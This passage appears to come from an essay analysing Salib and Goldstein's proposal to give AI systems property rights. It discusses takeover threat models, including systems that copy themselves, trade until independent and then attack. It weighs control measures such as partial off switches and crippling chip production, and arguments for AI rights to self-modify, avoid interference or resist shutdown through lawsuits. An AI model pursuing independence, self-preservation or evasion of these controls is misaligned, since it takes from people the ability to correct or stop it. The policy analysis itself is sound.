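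They point out that humans did not respect the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often did not respect that of humans from other cultures. Salib and Goldstein could reply that dodos had nothing to sell. The second comparison is more troubling, because many of the people whose property was taken were trading partners. European settlers in North America bought furs from Native Americans for generations and took their land anyway. As in the example of the meals, the land was worth more to the settlers than the trade.

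A better reply is that AI systems would already have a legal order to work within. Salib and Goldstein think that law helps rivals coordinate because each knows what to expect from the others. AI systems that had earned money for years under human courts would take a risk by abandoning those courts, because they would then have to rely on partners that had just robbed a weaker party and might rob them next.

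This reply is weaker if AI systems can inspect one another's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because they could then trust one another without the courts. But the reply gives people a reason to set up such a legal order while AI systems still need them.

### Partners that can copy themselves

Human officials have to recruit other people to become powerful, but an AI system can copy itself. Critics in online discussions of the proposal object that the copies could share memories and run many machines at once, so the system would need fewer partners other than its own copies.

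Copying also affects what people can sell. A lawyer may hire an accountant who is slower than she is at preparing tax returns, because doing them herself would take time she could bill to clients. An AI system that is short of time can run another copy of itself instead of hiring someone. Salib and Goldstein answer that each copy needs chips and electricity, so the system still has to choose how to use them. The case for hiring people then depends entirely on whether chips and electricity are scarce.

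Some defenders of AI property rights reply that copies offering the same service would compete for customers and drive down their own earnings. This competition might restrain copies that each want money for themselves, but it would not restrain copies that share a goal and pool their earnings. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that identical copies able to coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker.

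Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems no right to reproduce, since AI systems can multiply in moments rather than over the years it takes people to raise a child. They would also deny AI systems a right to improve themselves and a right to extensive privacy, because privacy could hide the development of dangerous abilities.

The proposal leaves open whether AI systems should vote. Foreign companies and noncitizens already own property without being able to vote in most elections, and governments seldom tax them into ruin, because their business is valuable. AI systems can be copied, which is a strong argument against giving them the vote. If each copy counted as a voter, whoever had the most computers could win the election.

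### Rights that help a system outgrow its partners

An AI system that earns money could spend it on research, weapons or political influence. It might trade peacefully until it no longer needed people, and then attack from a much stronger position. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but their payoffs understate it. The prize for attacking stays at 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded, but in reality trade would make people richer and give an attacker more to take.

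Their main reply is that a moderately powerful AI system without rights would attack soon anyway, so at worst, giving it rights would only delay the war, though they concede that the later war could be more destructive. The forum post *Beyond Control* also accepts the prisoner's dilemma and warns that a strategy of control may be "dangerously unstable". But anyone who rejects the prisoner's dilemma has little reason to accept their reply. If developers can keep such systems under control, or train them not to mind being switched off, there is no early war to delay, and property rights could create a new danger.

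Salib and Goldstein also want to attach duties to the rights. Once an AI system has property and customers, V is above zero, and a court can threaten it with fines or exclusion from some markets. The law could forbid it to increase its own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require it to report how it uses its computing power. Courts would base the penalty for a breach on how far it helped the system towards independence, since the breach might not have harmed anyone yet.

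Another rule would stop AI systems from getting better at work that people still do best. The law would then keep AI systems dependent on people, somewhat as Norway's rules on oil money have kept its government dependent on taxpayers. But people would lose the considerable benefits of better machines in those fields.

The deterrence formula implies that these duties would fail when an AI system is close to independence, which is when people most need the penalties to work. G is then enormous, because a breach might free the system from human control altogether, and V is falling, because the system will soon have no use for the customers it would lose.

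For this reason Salib and Goldstein also want people to have other ways to keep an attack on them dangerous for AI systems. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose a war, since people could manage without those chips much more easily than AI systems could. These measures do not depend on people's work having value, so they might still protect people after trade no longer did.

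### Refusing a deal and removing a ruler

If the proposal worked, AI systems would depend on people for something people could withhold. That would let people refuse a deal with an AI system, but it would not let them remove the system the way voters can remove a ruler.

In the example, a human who stops selling meals loses a third of his income, while the AI system loses about 5 percent of its output, or nothing if somebody else sells it meals at the same price. To put much pressure on it, people would have to refuse together, and each would be tempted to keep selling. An election solves this problem by counting everyone's votes together and making the result binding on those who disagreed.

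Trade also distributes influence differently from voting. A retired person has one vote like any other citizen, but may have nothing an AI system would buy. Refusing to trade protects a person only from a bad bargain. If an AI system pollutes his water while trading with others, he needs a court or a government to stop it.

The proposal could even weaken the control people have now. A developer can currently withdraw a model for any reason, but would need a better reason if the AI system could sue those who destroyed it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that human rights conflict all the time and that legal systems resolve these conflicts. It argues that AI systems can have rights and still have an off switch, provided the law balances the rights on both sides and follows due process.

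*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes a similar argument about product recalls. If an AI system were a legal person, a recall could not violate its fundamental rights, but the law could limit those rights to protect people, as laws against hate speech limit free speech. The paper also agrees with Salib and Goldstein that AI systems have more reason to work within the law if the law takes account of what they want.

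An AI system with such protections would be almost as secure as a federal judge, but unlike a judge, it might come to control the army and the budget. A hearing also takes time, during which a dangerous system could copy itself. The law could let officials suspend a system before its hearing. But the easier it is to suspend a system, the less it can rely on its rights, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires that reliance for the system to choose trade over war.

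*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems much broader rights. It argues that systems will not become aligned of their own accord while people force them to fake agreement with human values. It therefore proposes a right to modify themselves and a right to be free from any interference they have not consented to. Salib and Goldstein reject a right to self-improvement because people would be less likely to honour the rights of a system that might suddenly become far stronger than they are. Their position is safer for people, because a system with both rights proposed in *Against Coercion* could lawfully make itself independent of human trade, and people would have no lawful way to stop it.
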